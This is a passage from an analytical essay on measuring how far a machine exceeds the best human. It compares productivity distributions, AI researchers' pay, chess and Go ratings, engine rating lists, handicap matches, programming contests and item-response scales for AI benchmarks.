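| Pure power law | 5 | 2% | infinite if α is 2 or less |
| Poisson | 0 | 0% | finite |
| Undecided | 21 | 9% | – |

The power law with a cutoff fit best in more samples than any other distribution. It behaves like a power law up to some level and then falls off exponentially, which is roughly what the SD in agriculture suggested. The pure power law, which had fit best in 2012, did so in only five samples.

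The shares depend heavily on the last tie-break. Without it, 58% of the samples are undecided, 32% go to the exponential or the power law with a cutoff, and 10% go to other curves. The tie-break also works against the lognormal, which counts as flexible. In agriculture, no comparison ruled out either the lognormal or the power law with a cutoff, and the tie-break assigned the sample to the power law with a cutoff. Joo and colleagues defend the tie-break with simulations, in which it raised the share of correct answers from 58% to 91%. This supports the tie-break, but the success rate depends on how often each curve is the true one in the simulation, and nobody knows how often each is true of real jobs.

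The lognormal does better in research, the occupation that matters most to forecasts of AI progress, than in the overall table. Pairwise comparisons alone were enough to identify the best-fitting distribution in 13 of the 54 research fields. The lognormal fit best in nine of these, including mathematics, statistics and genetics. The power law with a cutoff fit best in three, and the pure power law in one, international relations. The bell curve was selected in 11 cases, all of them ordinary jobs such as bank telling and paper sorting, and only after the last tie-break.

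### Newer data on scientists and other workers

Under Lotka's law, the number of scientists with *n* papers falls as 1/*n*². The share with more than *n* papers then falls roughly as 1/*n*, so α is 1 and the SD doesn't converge as the sample grows. *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (2026) tested this on a group of highly productive researchers whose output spanned more than two orders of magnitude. A lognormal described the data much better than a power law did. About half of the synthetic samples drawn from the fitted lognormal matched the curve less closely than the real data did, so the real data look like an ordinary draw from it. According to the paper, however, earlier work found departures from the lognormal in the upper tail, where the best human is.

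An economics paper, *Worker Quality, Matching and Productivity Slowdown* (2025), reaches the opposite result for the quality of top workers. Its α of 1.48 implies an infinite SD, but the evidence for this is weak. The paper plots the logarithm of each worker's rank against the logarithm of quality and takes α from the slope. A pure power law gives a straight line on such a plot, but many other distributions give a nearly straight one over a limited range. The standard error, below 0.0005, shows that the slope is precise, not that a straight line is right, and the plotted line flattens at the lower end. The power law was also needed to get a tractable formula for how firms match workers, and the paper checks only whether the assumption is reasonable.

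Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025), in *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, used a survey rather than counts of papers. The survey asked professors at about 150 American institutions how much salary they would give up for more research money or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would pay 10 cents for a dollar of research funding and $68 to avoid an hour of administration. A professor who expects to do a lot with extra resources should offer more for them, so how productive each one expects to be can be inferred from the answers, using a model of how researchers divide their time.

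Within a major field, the professor at the 90th percentile was about 52 times as productive as the one at the 10th. Within narrower fields, and with controls for other differences, the ratio was about 29. If productivity were lognormal, a ratio of 29 would put the 99.9th percentile at 58 times the median. The AI experts' estimate used in the previous section's lognormal example was 3.7 times.

Those two numbers measure different things, because productivity as the professors understood it covers everything a researcher gets out of a given amount of time and money. Bertolotti and colleagues also call their results plausible upper bounds. The professors' answers are about hypothetical choices, and the method can't separate a professor's own ability from advantages built up over a career. The upper tail of the estimates follows a power law, so whether the standard deviation is finite depends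 on the exponent α.

### How heavy the tails are

How heavy a distribution's tail is matters more than whether the distribution is heavy-tailed. Daniel and Todd, in *How much does performance differ between people?* (2021), reviewed studies from several disciplines and compared the share of the total that comes from the top 1%. The first two columns of the table below give four of their cases. The other two columns are calculated by assuming that each case follows a lognormal distribution with the same top-1% share.

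| Measure | Share of top 1% | Best of 1,000, as a multiple of the median | Rarity of the people who dominate the SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers by scientists with long careers | 4.0% | 6 | 1 in 8 |
| Citations of such scientists | 7% | 14 | 1 in 22 |
| World income in 2005 | 21% | 110 | 1 in 850 |
| Value of start-ups funded by Y Combinator | over 80% | 18,000 | 1 in 8 billion |

The last column shows when a finite SD is usable. If the logs of the scores have an SD of σ, people about 2σ SDs above the middle of the log scale contribute most to the average squared score, and so to the SD. For papers, σ is 0.58, so these people are only 1.15 SDs above the middle, and a sample of a thousand scientists contains more than a hundred people at least that far up. For start-ups, σ is about 3.2, and the companies that dominate the SD are rarer than one in several billion. Their SD is finite in theory,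 but no sample of start-ups will ever be large enough to estimate it.

Daniel and Todd give a top 1% share of 3 to 3.7% in routine jobs such as cook or mail carrier, where they report a bell curve. That figure looks too high, and they warn that they had not double-checked every spreadsheet. The top 1% of a bell curve has a 3.7% share only if the SD is as large as the mean, and then about one cook in six would have negative output. With a more realistic SD of a third of the mean, the share would be 1.9%, and the best of a thousand cooks would produce about twice as much as the median one. The full range of top 1% shares is therefore closer to 2% to 80% than 3% to 80%. This hardly changes their conclusion that heavy-tailed distributions differ far more from each other than the mildest of them differs from a bell curve.

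They also noticed that the same quantity tends to have a heavier tail in more select groups. For example, citations are more unequal among scientists who publish in *Nature* than among those who publish in less prestigious journals. If citations followed a bell curve, they would be more equal in the more select group, because the best scientists would be bunched together. Stricter selection into a profession therefore doesn't necessarily narrow the relative gap between its best and median members.

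### How small differences in skill become large differences in output

The most commonly mentioned explanation for lopsided output is multiplication. If output is the product of intelligence, effort and social skill, it will be more lopsided than any of them. But the effect can be small. In the forum discussion of *How much does performance differ between people*, a commenter simulated the product of two normally distributed abilities, each with a mean of 100 and an SD of 15, and found that the top 1% of people contributed only 1.6% of the total. With ten such abilities, all unrelated, the share would still be only about 3%, but it would reach about 13% if the same people were best at all ten. Multiplying ordinary abilities gives extreme results only when there are a great many of them or when they are correlated.

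When a project has many steps, small differences in workers' reliability can produce large differences in output. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021) describes "o-ring production", in which one mistake ruins the whole product. If a project has 50 steps, a worker who gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 8% of such projects, while one who gets each right 99% of the time finishes 61%, nearly eight times as many.

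Measuring the gap in completion rates can set an impossible threshold above the human range. If these two workers were the median and the best human, a machine that exceeded the best by twice the gap would have to finish 166% of its projects, but even a machine that never made a mistake would finish only 100%. If the gap were measured by the logarithm of the error rate instead, the threshold would be one error in 2,500 steps, which is demanding but possible.

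Differences in output can also compound over time, which Aguinis and colleagues call cumulative advantage. In their example, a wide receiver in American football catches a few good passes, so the quarterback throws to him more often, and his totals rise even if he never gets faster. If two researchers start with equal output, and one's grows by 15% a year while the other's grows by 10%, the first will be producing almost four times as much after 30 years.

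But Joo and colleagues, using the same data, concluded that such feedback isn't needed to explain most samples. In their account, some people produce more per year than others, and the gap in total output grows at a steady rate. Neither conclusion is very secure, because both infer a cause from the shape of a curve, and different causes can produce the same shape.

Luck alone can produce a heavy tail, even without differences in skill. Of the 8,976 people who had served in the US House of Representatives, 173 had served more than 13 terms, while a bell curve would predict 13 people. O'Boyle and Aguinis treat this as evidence of exceptional performers. But if every member had the same 29% chance of leaving after each term, the average member would still serve 3.42 terms, as members actually did, and about 100 people would serve more than 13. Luck could therefore account for most of the 173.

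### The pay of AI researchers

In some markets, small differences in skill produce large differences in reward because buyers all want the best. The economist Sherwin Rosen called this the superstar effect, and Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) applies it to AI researchers. By its rough estimates, a postdoc earns about $50,000 a year, most researchers at a leading laboratory earn around $1 million, and a superstar earns more than $30 million.

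Rosen's effect requires that one person's work can reach a large market and that quantity is a poor substitute for quality. Actors meet the first condition and truck drivers don't. An actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times the median for actors, compared with 1.4 times the median for truck drivers. AI research meets both conditions. A better training method reaches every user of a model at once, and because computing power limits how many experiments a laboratory can run, hiring more people doesn't make up for choosing the wrong experiments.

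Epoch AI gives the example of a laboratory that can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar researcher learns something from three of them, and a very good researcher from two. Adding more very good researchers barely helps, because they tend to find the same two insights. The superstar is 1.5 times as good by this count but could still be worth many times a very good researcher's salary.

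Epoch AI concludes that a hundredfold difference in pay need not reflect a hundredfold difference in quality, and says it knows of no good way to quantify a researcher's quality. High pay also has other causes, including the trade secrets that top researchers know and the teams that many of them manage. This seems right, and it makes pay a poor scale for measuring machines. With median pay of $1 million and top pay of $30 million, a definition of superintelligence that adds twice the gap to the top value would set the bar at $88 million. Meta has reportedly offered researchers packages of $100 million. If that were one year's pay, a researcher who accepted it would exceed the bar, and recalculating with that researcher as the best human would raise the bar to almost $300 million.

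### Past results and predictable performance

All the counts so far measure the spread of past results, which Daniel and Todd distinguish from the spread of performance that someone could have predicted. Lottery winnings, for example, have an extremely heavy-tailed distribution, but every ticket was worth the same before the draw. A definition of superintelligence presumably concerns what people can do reliably, so the predictable spread is the relevant one.

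The difference between the two can be large. Suppose the logarithm of output has an SD of 1, and skill and luck contribute equally to its variance. The best of 1,000 people typically produces 22 times as much as the median person. If everyone started again with the same skill but fresh luck, the top performer from the first round would typically produce only 4.7 times as much as the median. Doubling the gap puts the bar at 64 times the median in the first case and 12 times in the second.

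Some of the spread is predictable. Daniel and Todd find the best evidence in science, where past citations predict future citations and Nobel Prizes. Scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, also predict later achievement in mathematics. Bertolotti and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in scientific output to differences in productivity, though those differences include any advantages a professor has already built up. Outside science, a Canadian programme's ratings of inventions also predicted success well. According to a commenter on Daniel and Todd's review, 55% of the inventions with the highest rating became commercial successes, and none of those with the lowest did. Daniel and Todd's best guess is that predictable performance is heavy-tailed in many complex jobs, but they call this debatable and say their review made them slightly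 less confident of it.

The heaviest tails, those of start-up values and superstar pay, seem to occur mostly in markets that multiply small advantages. Citations also partly multiply small advantages, since people tend to cite the papers that everyone else cites. Paper counts reflect a person's own work more closely, and their spread is moderate enough for the standard deviation to be usable. Even for paper counts, nobody has separated ability from hours, funding and co-authors, so the data don't show that ability itself has a heavy tail.

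A count of papers has a true zero and no upper limit, so it also gives an exact distance above the best human, but that distance soon stops measuring skill. A program that published 1,000 articles in the agricultural journals would be 393 SDs above the mean of the human researchers, and it could do this by running many copies of itself, each no better than a competent scientist. A large difference in output between people is at least some evidence of a difference in ability, since they all have the same 24 hours in a day, but for a program that can work in parallel it may only reflect the number of computers available.

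## Ratings from games and contests

If any kind of evidence gives a measure of distance that keeps its meaning above the best human, game ratings should. A program can write more articles by running more copies of itself, but it can win a chess game only by playing better moves than its opponent. Programs too strong for any person can still play each other, so their ratings don't stop at the human limit.

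### Ratings as odds

The physicist Arpad Elo designed the rating system that chess uses. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, the system predicts that the stronger player's average score per game will be

*E* = 1/(1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>),

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives an expected score of 0.76, 400 points gives 0.91 and 800 points gives 0.99. When a player does better than predicted, the rating goes up.

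The formula comes from a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each player has a strength *s*, and A beats B with probability *s*<sub>A</sub>/(*s*<sub>A</sub> + *s*<sub>B</sub>), so the odds of A winning are *s*<sub>A</sub> to *s*<sub>B</sub>. An Elo rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the player's strength, plus a constant. A 400-point lead therefore means odds of 10 to 1, and an 800-point lead means 100 to 1.

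*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* credits Toby Ord with observing that Bradley-Terry strengths form a true ratio scale. A player with zero strength always loses, and doubling a player's strength doubles the odds of winning against every opponent. Elo ratings are only an interval scale, because their zero is arbitrary, but their unit is much better founded than an IQ point, whose size comes from a convention about ranks. Anyone can check a 400-point Elo gap by having the two players play enough games, whether they are beginners or programs that no human could beat.

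### People and engines in chess

ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists the top International Chess Federation (FIDE) ratings for December 2026. Magnus Carlsen is first with 2804, his lowest rating since 2010, and Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura are 12 points behind. The best human's rating therefore hardly depends on one person, since it would fall by only 12 points if Carlsen retired, a difference of less than two percentage points in expected score.

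Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, summarised the FIDE chess rating list for August 2025. Its 201,015 players had a median rating of 1715 and an SD of 225. The grandmasters had a median of 2484, and the middle half were rated between 2409 and 2550. If their ratings followed a bell curve, their SD would be about 105.

The standard deviation is a sensible unit here because ratings aren't very heavy-tailed. Hjort (2026), in *Anyone for chess?*, studied the 15,424 active players rated 2100 or more and found that their ratings thin out faster than an exponential curve but more slowly than a bell curve, and that a power law fits them badly. But ratings are logarithms of strengths, and taking logarithms removes heavy tails. The strengths of top players are heavy-tailed, with a distribution somewhere between a lognormal and a power law.

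Chess programs, called engines, have much higher ratings. In *Real engine ELO*, a thread on a computer chess forum, De Billoëz (2026) puts Stockfish 17.1 at almost 3800 in blitz, where players have a few minutes for the whole game, and at 3600 in rapid, which is slower. The table uses 3600 for the engine and 2804 for the best human, a lead of 796 points.

| Reference group | Median | SD | Best-to-median gap | Engine's lead in SDs | Engine's lead in gaps |
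|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All FIDE-rated players | 1715 | 225 | 1,089 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Men rated 2100 or more | 2211 | 120 | 593 | 6.6 | 1.3 |
| Grandmasters | 2484 | 105 | 320 | 7.6 | 2.5 |

If superhuman chess required a lead of twice the best-to-median gap, Stockfish would pass when compared with grandmasters and fail by a wide margin when compared with all rated players. Using the blitz rating of 3800 would make every lead a quarter larger, but Stockfish would still pass only when compared with grandmasters.

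The engine's lead would look even larger if measured against a narrower group. According to ChessStats' *Top Standard Chess Players*, the world's top 100 averaged 2683 in June 2026, only about 120 points below Carlsen's present rating. The engine's lead is more than six times that distance. A wider group would make the lead look smaller. *UniMaia* (2026), a paper on programs that imitate human players, reports a median rapid rating near 1400 on Lichess, a free chess website. Lichess has its own scale, but many of its players never enter a FIDE tournament. If the median of everyone who plays chess were 1000 on the FIDE scale, the engine's lead would be only 0.4 times the gap between that median and Carlsen.

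Administrators can also change the reference group. ChessBase's *Recent scientific research on chess skill and its development* reports that men once needed a rating of 2205 to enter the FIDE list. From 1993 FIDE lowered the minimum in steps to 1000, then raised it to 1400 in 2024. The average rating on the list fell sharply as weaker players joined, which would have widened the gap between the best player and the typical one even if nobody's play had changed.

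The best player's form matters most in the narrow groups. With Carlsen's August 2025 rating of 2839, the engine would lead by 2.1 grandmaster gaps instead of 2.5.

The choice between ratings and strengths makes an even larger difference, although both scales are legitimate and describe the same winning odds. For all rated players, adding twice the gap between Carlsen and the median player to Carlsen's rating gives a threshold of 4982. In Bradley-Terry strengths, Carlsen is 528 times as strong as the median player, so adding twice the gap gives a threshold of 1,582 times the median player's strength, or three times Carlsen's. That is 191 rating points above Carlsen, or 2995. Stockfish, rated 3600, is about 600 points above the strength-based threshold and 1,400 below the rating-based one.

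### The link between the two lists

The table subtracts a human rating from an engine rating as if they were on one scale, but hardly any games between humans and engines connect the two. The Elo formula uses only rating differences, so adding 500 points to every engine's rating would not change any prediction about games between engines. John Kominek, an engine tester, said in a reply to De Billoëz that the blitz and rapid lists for engines are also two separate pools of players. Lichess warns its players that ratings compare people only within one pool.

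The Swedish Chess Computer Association, which published a list of engine ratings until 2023, used to adjust those ratings to match human ones. According to a history quoted by Kominek, these corrections lowered the list by about 280 points between 1985 and 2000, including 100 points in the final year. No one has made a comparable correction using games on equal terms between top engines and top humans since engines became unbeatable.

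Even a single engine has several ratings. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026), which reports results from a volunteer testing group, rates Stockfish 18 at 3829 in Chess324, which uses 324 starting positions, and at 4093 in Chess960, which shuffles the back row in 960 ways. The difference of 264 points is larger than the standard deviation of ratings among all FIDE-rated humans. Neither rating is wrong, but both are for games that differ from standard chess, so they don't show how far Stockfish is from Carlsen.

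The statistical method also matters. In *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt?*, Larry Kaufman compared two rating lists that agree at around 3500. Engines at the level of strong amateurs were rated 200 to 250 points higher on one list than on the other, a difference Kaufman attributed to the programs that calculate the ratings. The distance from a strong amateur to the best engine therefore differs by about one human SD between the two lists.

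Engines' ratings from games against people have sometimes differed greatly from their ratings on engine lists. In the forum thread *Lichess Blitz rating to FIDE rating*, a participant noted that the engine Zahak was rated 3270 on an engine list but only about 2400 on Lichess. Zahak may have played mostly other programs on Lichess, so this comparison doesn't show where it would rank among humans.

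### What a hundred losses show

Games between the best humans and the best engine could connect the lists, but only if the humans score some points. If a grandmaster loses all 100 games, the fitted rating gap is infinite, because the formula predicts a score of exactly zero only at an infinite gap.

The result does give a lower limit on the lead. If the grandmaster had a chance *p* of avoiding defeat in each game, the chance of 100 straight losses would be (1 − *p*)<sup>100</sup>. This is 5% when *p* is 2.95%, so with 95% confidence the true chance is no higher. Odds of 97.05 to 2.95 are about 33 to 1, which corresponds to a lead of 607 rating points. The match gives no upper limit, so a lead of 6,000 points would also be consistent with it.

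At a 700-point gap, the formula predicts that the weaker player will score 1.7 points on average in 100 games, and will score nothing in roughly one such match out of six. This contradicts De Billoëz, who writes that a lead of more than 700 points leaves the weaker player with no chance, even in 100 games.

Playing ten times as many games raises the lower limit by only about 400 points. Carlsen would have to lose about 835,000 games without a draw to show that an engine is 2,178 points above him, which is twice the gap for all rated players.

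### Chains of opponents

Testers avoid matches between very unequal players by measuring large gaps in steps. If A beats B at odds of 10 to 1, and B beats C at 10 to 1, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A beats C at 100 to 1. A strong engine can therefore be rated far above a weak one without playing it, as long as a chain of intermediate opponents connects them.

The method assumes that the odds multiply. Kominek, in the discussion with De Billoëz, describes a 2023 experiment in which they didn't. Several versions of Stockfish first played a full tournament, with limits of up to 2<sup>18</sup> (about 262,000) positions searched per move. Above that limit, each version played only against itself with different search budgets.

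Versions 10 and 11 climbed past 4000 on the resulting scale, while versions 12 to 15.1, which evaluate positions with a neural network, levelled off around 3600. Yet Kominek says that version 10 would lose heavily to version 15.1 at the same search budget. Version 10 also got a higher rating from the chain than version 11, but when the two played 648 games with about 537 million positions per move, version 11 won 123, lost 50 and drew the rest.

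The versions differed in how well they exploited their own weaker copies, and those differences carried up the chain. Kominek's remedy is to play many games between versions, both near each other and further apart. Error margins don't reveal the problem. Most entries in the engine lists that Banks reports have margins of about 5 to 20 points, but these reflect the number of games and assume that the rating model is right.

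Human ratings have a milder version of the same fault. Kominek says that when two people's ratings are far apart, the stronger player scores less than the formula predicts, perhaps because people accept quick draws. If Kominek is right about the scores, Carlsen's 1,089-point lead over the median player doesn't reliably measure his odds against that player.

### Draws and perfect play

Strong engines rarely make a losing mistake, so they mostly draw when they start from the normal position. If a weaker engine can secure a draw in a fixed share of games, its average score can't fall below half that share, however strong its opponent becomes. If it can secure draws in half of all games, the stronger engine can score at most 75%, which caps the measured rating gap at 191 points. With guaranteed draws in 90% of games, the cap is 35 points.

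Kominek found that the neural-network versions of Stockfish could always draw some of the games in the test set, and thinks this is why their ratings levelled off around 3600. Even a perfect player's rating would be limited on that scale, because its opponents would also have learned how not to lose.

The ceiling therefore depends on the opponents and the conditions. A perfect player would draw most games against another near-perfect player and could still beat a grandmaster every time. According to Kominek, giving both engines more time reduces mistakes and narrows the gap between them. This is one reason an engine can have a lower rating in rapid than in blitz without playing any worse. For the same reason, a threshold such as 4982 might be impossible to reach in slow chess, even for a program that never makes a mistake.

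How draws are counted also changes the size of a rating gap. In the match between Stockfish 11 and Stockfish 10, counting each draw as half a win gives version 11 a lead of 39 points. Ignoring the 475 draws leaves version 11 with 123 wins and 50 losses, which would give a lead of 156 points. Bradley and Terry's original model has no draws, so it doesn't determine which figure to use.

Engine testers reduce draws by starting from openings that favour one side. In the 243,600 games covered by *STC Rating List November 20, 2025* (2025), White won 29.4%, Black won 6.0%, and 64.5% were drawn. Engines usually play each opening twice, swapping colours, to keep such tests fair. The Stockfish developers report that version 19 gained up to 44 points on version 18 and won more than three times as many of these game pairs as it lost. Odds of three to one correspond to 191 points, so counting decided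 pairs instead of single games would make the improvement look more than four times as large.

Engine matches from unbalanced openings still measure skill at chess, because holding a bad position is a chess skill. The y-axis essay questions this, since good engines would never have reached such positions by themselves. Unbalanced openings also show differences between engines that the normal starting position hides, but the testers choose how unbalanced the openings are, and therefore how much difference in skill a rating point represents.

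### Cycles

Ratings put every player on a single scale, which fails when A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Suppose the favorite in each pairing wins 75% of the time. Ratings based only on the first two pairings would put A 191 points above B and B 191 points above C. They would predict that A scores 90% against C, but A actually scores 25%. Ratings fitted to all three pairings would make the players equal and predict a score of 50% in each.

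In 2022, researchers trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It beat KataGo in the great majority of games, but human amateurs far weaker than KataGo could beat it. No set of ratings can fit all three results. A program's rating above the best human summarises its results against the opponents it has met, and may not predict how it will do against a new opponent that looks for its weaknesses.

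### Handicaps as another unit

Measuring the distance between players by handicap avoids most of these problems. The stronger player accepts a large enough disadvantage to give both players an equal chance of winning. Humans can then score points against a superhuman machine, and there is no need to connect separate rating lists.

In handicap games of Go, the weaker player puts extra stones on the board before the game begins. Amateur ranks are spaced roughly one stone apart. A stone is a natural unit, but it doesn't correspond to a fixed number of Elo points, because strong players turn the same advantage into a win more reliably than beginners do.

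In handicap chess, the stronger player usually starts without a piece. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, has special versions for these games. Grandmaster Matthew Sadler reported on their games in 2024 on Lichess. Without its queen's knight, Leela scored about 92% against players with an average rating of 2389, which gave it a performance rating of 2818. Without its king's knight, its performance rating was 2901 against a somewhat weaker field.

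Nakamura, one of the world's best players, then tried three handicaps in fast games. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew a match in bullet (even faster than blitz) when Leela played without its queen. In blitz, he lost 14–2 when Leela played without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it played without a rook.

A score of 14–2 means odds of 7 to 1, or a rating difference of 338 points, while 9.5–4.5 means a difference of 130 points. The larger handicap was therefore worth only about 200 points more to Nakamura, although Leela's hardware had also improved between the matches.

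The fair handicap changes with the time limit. Before the rook match, Kaufman estimated in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* that a knight would be about right for Nakamura with 10 minutes plus 5 seconds per move, and a rook with 3 minutes plus 2 seconds. Another forum member doubted that the extra time could be worth 338 points to anyone. The rook match showed that Kaufman had underestimated Leela in blitz, but games at slower speeds suggest that time matters a great deal. In a classical match in January 2025, grandmaster Joel Benjamin was leading Leela 4–3 with one game left, according to a post quoted by Blass (2025) in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*. Leela gave up a knight in that match, as it did in its 14–2 win over Nakamura.

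Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes slower, over-the-board games against people. Playing without both knights, Leela won one game, drew three and lost one, for a performance rating of 1743. Five games are too few for a precise rating, and one draw came from a computer crash, but the organisers found the result surprisingly low compared with faster games. By March 2026 the project was testing larger handicaps in blitz. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player rated above 2500 in Lichess blitz to finish ahead over 30 games, with Leela starting without its queen and the opponent without a knight.

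Time is another possible handicap. In 2020 the Stockfish developers estimated that version 11, running on an ordinary four-core processor, would be an even match for the human champion with a thousandth of the champion's time, or about seven seconds against two hours. The estimate did not come from a match, and later versions are stronger.

Handicaps can show how far a machine is above the best human, but they can't easily express that distance in units of human spread. That would require finding the handicap that makes Carlsen and the median player equal, then deciding what twice that handicap means. Giving up two rooks is not necessarily twice as hard as giving up one, and a queen handicap can't be doubled because a player has only one queen. Time ratios can be multiplied, but a thousandfold increase in thinking time helps an engine and a person by different amounts.

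### Programming contests

Ratings also exist for tasks closer to paid work. On Codeforces, a programming contest website, everyone in a contest gets the same problems, and finishing above another entrant counts much like beating them in a game. Companies usually estimate an AI system's rating by giving it problems from past contests and comparing its results with those of the human entrants. In February 2026, Google reported a rating of 3,455 for its Gemini 3 Deep Think system, which only a handful of people exceeded.

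A system rated above every human would be expected to finish ahead of any one person in most contests, but the rating wouldn't show how much better the system's programs are. At the 2025 world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems, and the best human team solved 11. A far stronger system would also have solved 12. When several entrants solve everything, time and failed attempts decide their order, and a machine can be faster than people without being able to solve anything harder. Harder problems would separate the machines again, but if no human can solve them, the human spread on those problems is zero.

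### When winning is not the point

The y-axis essay's main objection to using ratings more widely is that most work isn't a contest. A model that beats another in 99.9% of coding contests has winning odds of about 1,000 to 1, but that doesn't make it a thousand times better at programming. The odds measure how consistently it wins, and a small advantage can be enough to win almost every time.

The essay's reply is that this matters much less in games, because being good at a game is nearly the same as being likely to win it. Chess players differ in calculation and opening knowledge, but the result is what counts. The essay adds, however, that an engine that never loses to a human would have infinitely good odds, yet few people would call it infinitely better at chess. Much of its advantage comes from never making a clear mistake, which is only part of what people admire in a chess player.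 That is a fair point about admiration, but it doesn't undermine a rating as a measure of the ability to win.

Games also differ in how much luck they involve. The better player wins more reliably in chess than in backgammon, so a rating gap in one game doesn't represent the same difference in skill as an equal gap in the other.

For ordinary work, the rating gap between two people can depend on the length of the contest. Suppose one person answers 60% of questions correctly, another answers 50%, and whoever gets more right wins. On a test of 10 questions, the better person wins about two thirds of the time, which is a lead of about 130 rating points. On 100 questions the lead is about 430 points, and on 1,000 questions about 2,200, although neither person has improved. Large gaps also grow faster than small ones as the test gets longer, so a machine's lead would change even if it were measured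 as a multiple of the gap between humans. Models of test scores use nearly the same mathematics but treat each question as a separate opponent, which removes this dependence on length.

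## Ability scales estimated from test scores

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that place people and test questions on a single scale. It treats a test much as Elo's system treats a chess tournament. Each question is an opponent, a correct answer is a win, and the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty determines the chance of winning. Psychometricians developed IRT for exams and aptitude tests, and AI researchers now use it to combine results from many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI models. Since questions can cover almost any kind of work, such a scale might measure a machine's lead over the best human in many fields besides board games. This would require equal steps on the scale to mean the same thing above the human range as within it.

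### From answers to abilities

In the simplest model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published in 1960, each person has an ability θ and each question a difficulty *b*. The chance of a correct answer is

*P* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−(θ − *b*)</sup>).

Someone whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. One unit of extra ability raises the chance to 73%, two units to 88% and three to 95%. Each unit multiplies the odds of success on every question by e, or about 2.7.

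This predicts that the ratio of two people's odds of answering correctly is the same on every question. Suppose Ana answers 80% of medium questions correctly and Ben answers 50%. Her odds are 4 to 1 and his are 1 to 1, so her odds should be four times his on any other questions. If Ana gets half of the hard questions right, Ben should get 20% of them right.

If he gets only 6% right, the Rasch model is wrong, but a two-parameter model can still fit. It gives each question a slope *a* as well as a difficulty:

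*P* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*a*(θ − *b*)</sup>).

A question with a steep slope separates people sharply. If the hard questions have a slope of 2 and the medium ones a slope of 1, Ana's odds on the hard questions are 4², or 16, times Ben's, which gives Ben his 6%. But when slopes differ, a unit of ability no longer multiplies the odds by the same factor on every question.

Nobody observes abilities or difficulties directly, so the software estimates them together. It starts from guesses, calculates how likely each person is to answer each question correctly, and adjusts all the values until the predictions match the answers as closely as possible. People move up the scale when they correctly answer questions that others get wrong, and questions move up when able people get them wrong.

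Joint fitting makes it possible to compare test-takers who never took the same test. Suppose an old AI model scores 50% on an easy benchmark and a new one scores 50% on a hard benchmark. A third model takes both, scoring 88% on the easy one and 12% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model is two units above the easy benchmark and two units below the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore four units above the easy one, and the new model is four units above the old one.

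The data don't determine the zero or the unit of the scale. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling them all and halving the slopes also changes no prediction. These choices don't affect a threshold of twice the best-to-median gap.

Slopes affect the estimates. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that two AI models with the same accuracy can receive different ability estimates if they fail different questions. For example, a test might have four equally difficult questions, two with a slope of 2 and two with a slope of 0.5. A model that passes only the two steep questions gets an estimate of 0.86, and one that passes only the two shallow questions gets −0.86. Both scored 50%, but their estimates differ by 1.7 units.

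### Perfect scores

A test-taker who answers everything correctly has no finite ability estimate, because a perfect score is always slightly more likely at a higher ability. Similarly, the rating gap was infinite for a grandmaster who lost every game to an engine.

A perfect score gives only a lower limit on ability. A perfect score on 100 equally difficult questions shows, with 95% confidence, that the test-taker's chance of success on each is at least 97%, which puts their ability at least 3.5 units above the questions' difficulty. A perfect score on 1,000 such questions raises that limit to 5.8 units.

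Most software avoids infinite estimates by assuming in advance that extreme abilities are unlikely. If it assumes that abilities follow a bell curve centred on the difficulty of the 100 questions, the most probable ability after a perfect score is 3.4 with an SD of 1 and 4.5 with an SD of 2. The difference between these estimates comes entirely from the assumed SD.

Leading AI models now regularly reach such ceilings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (research-level mathematics problems), 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (learning in unfamiliar environments), and 100% on ExploitBench (security). According to OpenAI, the ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench results are at the limit of what those tests can measure.

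A test's real ceiling can also be below 100%, because some benchmarks contain faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong for 2% of the questions, a model that makes no mistakes scores 98%. A model that scores 97% would then be 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, rather than the 3.5 units we would calculate if we assumed a ceiling of 100%.

### How the assumed curve sets the intervals

The link function converts the difference between ability and difficulty into a chance of success. Rasch's model uses the logistic curve, but other S-shaped curves would also work. Early psychometricians often used the cumulative normal curve, which approaches 100% faster. The Cauchy curve approaches 100% much more slowly, which could suit test-takers who occasionally slip on easy questions no matter how able they are.

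The table compares these curves and a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. The last column gives the success rate a machine would need to exceed the best human by twice the gap between the median and best humans, if the median human answers 50% of a set of questions correctly and the best human answers 90%.

| Link function | Step from 60% to 70%, relative to 50% to 60% | Step from 99% to 99.9%, relative to 50% to 90% | Success rate required |
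|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1.09 | 1.05 | 99.86% |
| Normal | 1.07 | 0.60 | 99.994% |
| Cauchy | 1.24 | 93 | 96.6% |
| Straight line | 1.00 | 0.02 | impossible |

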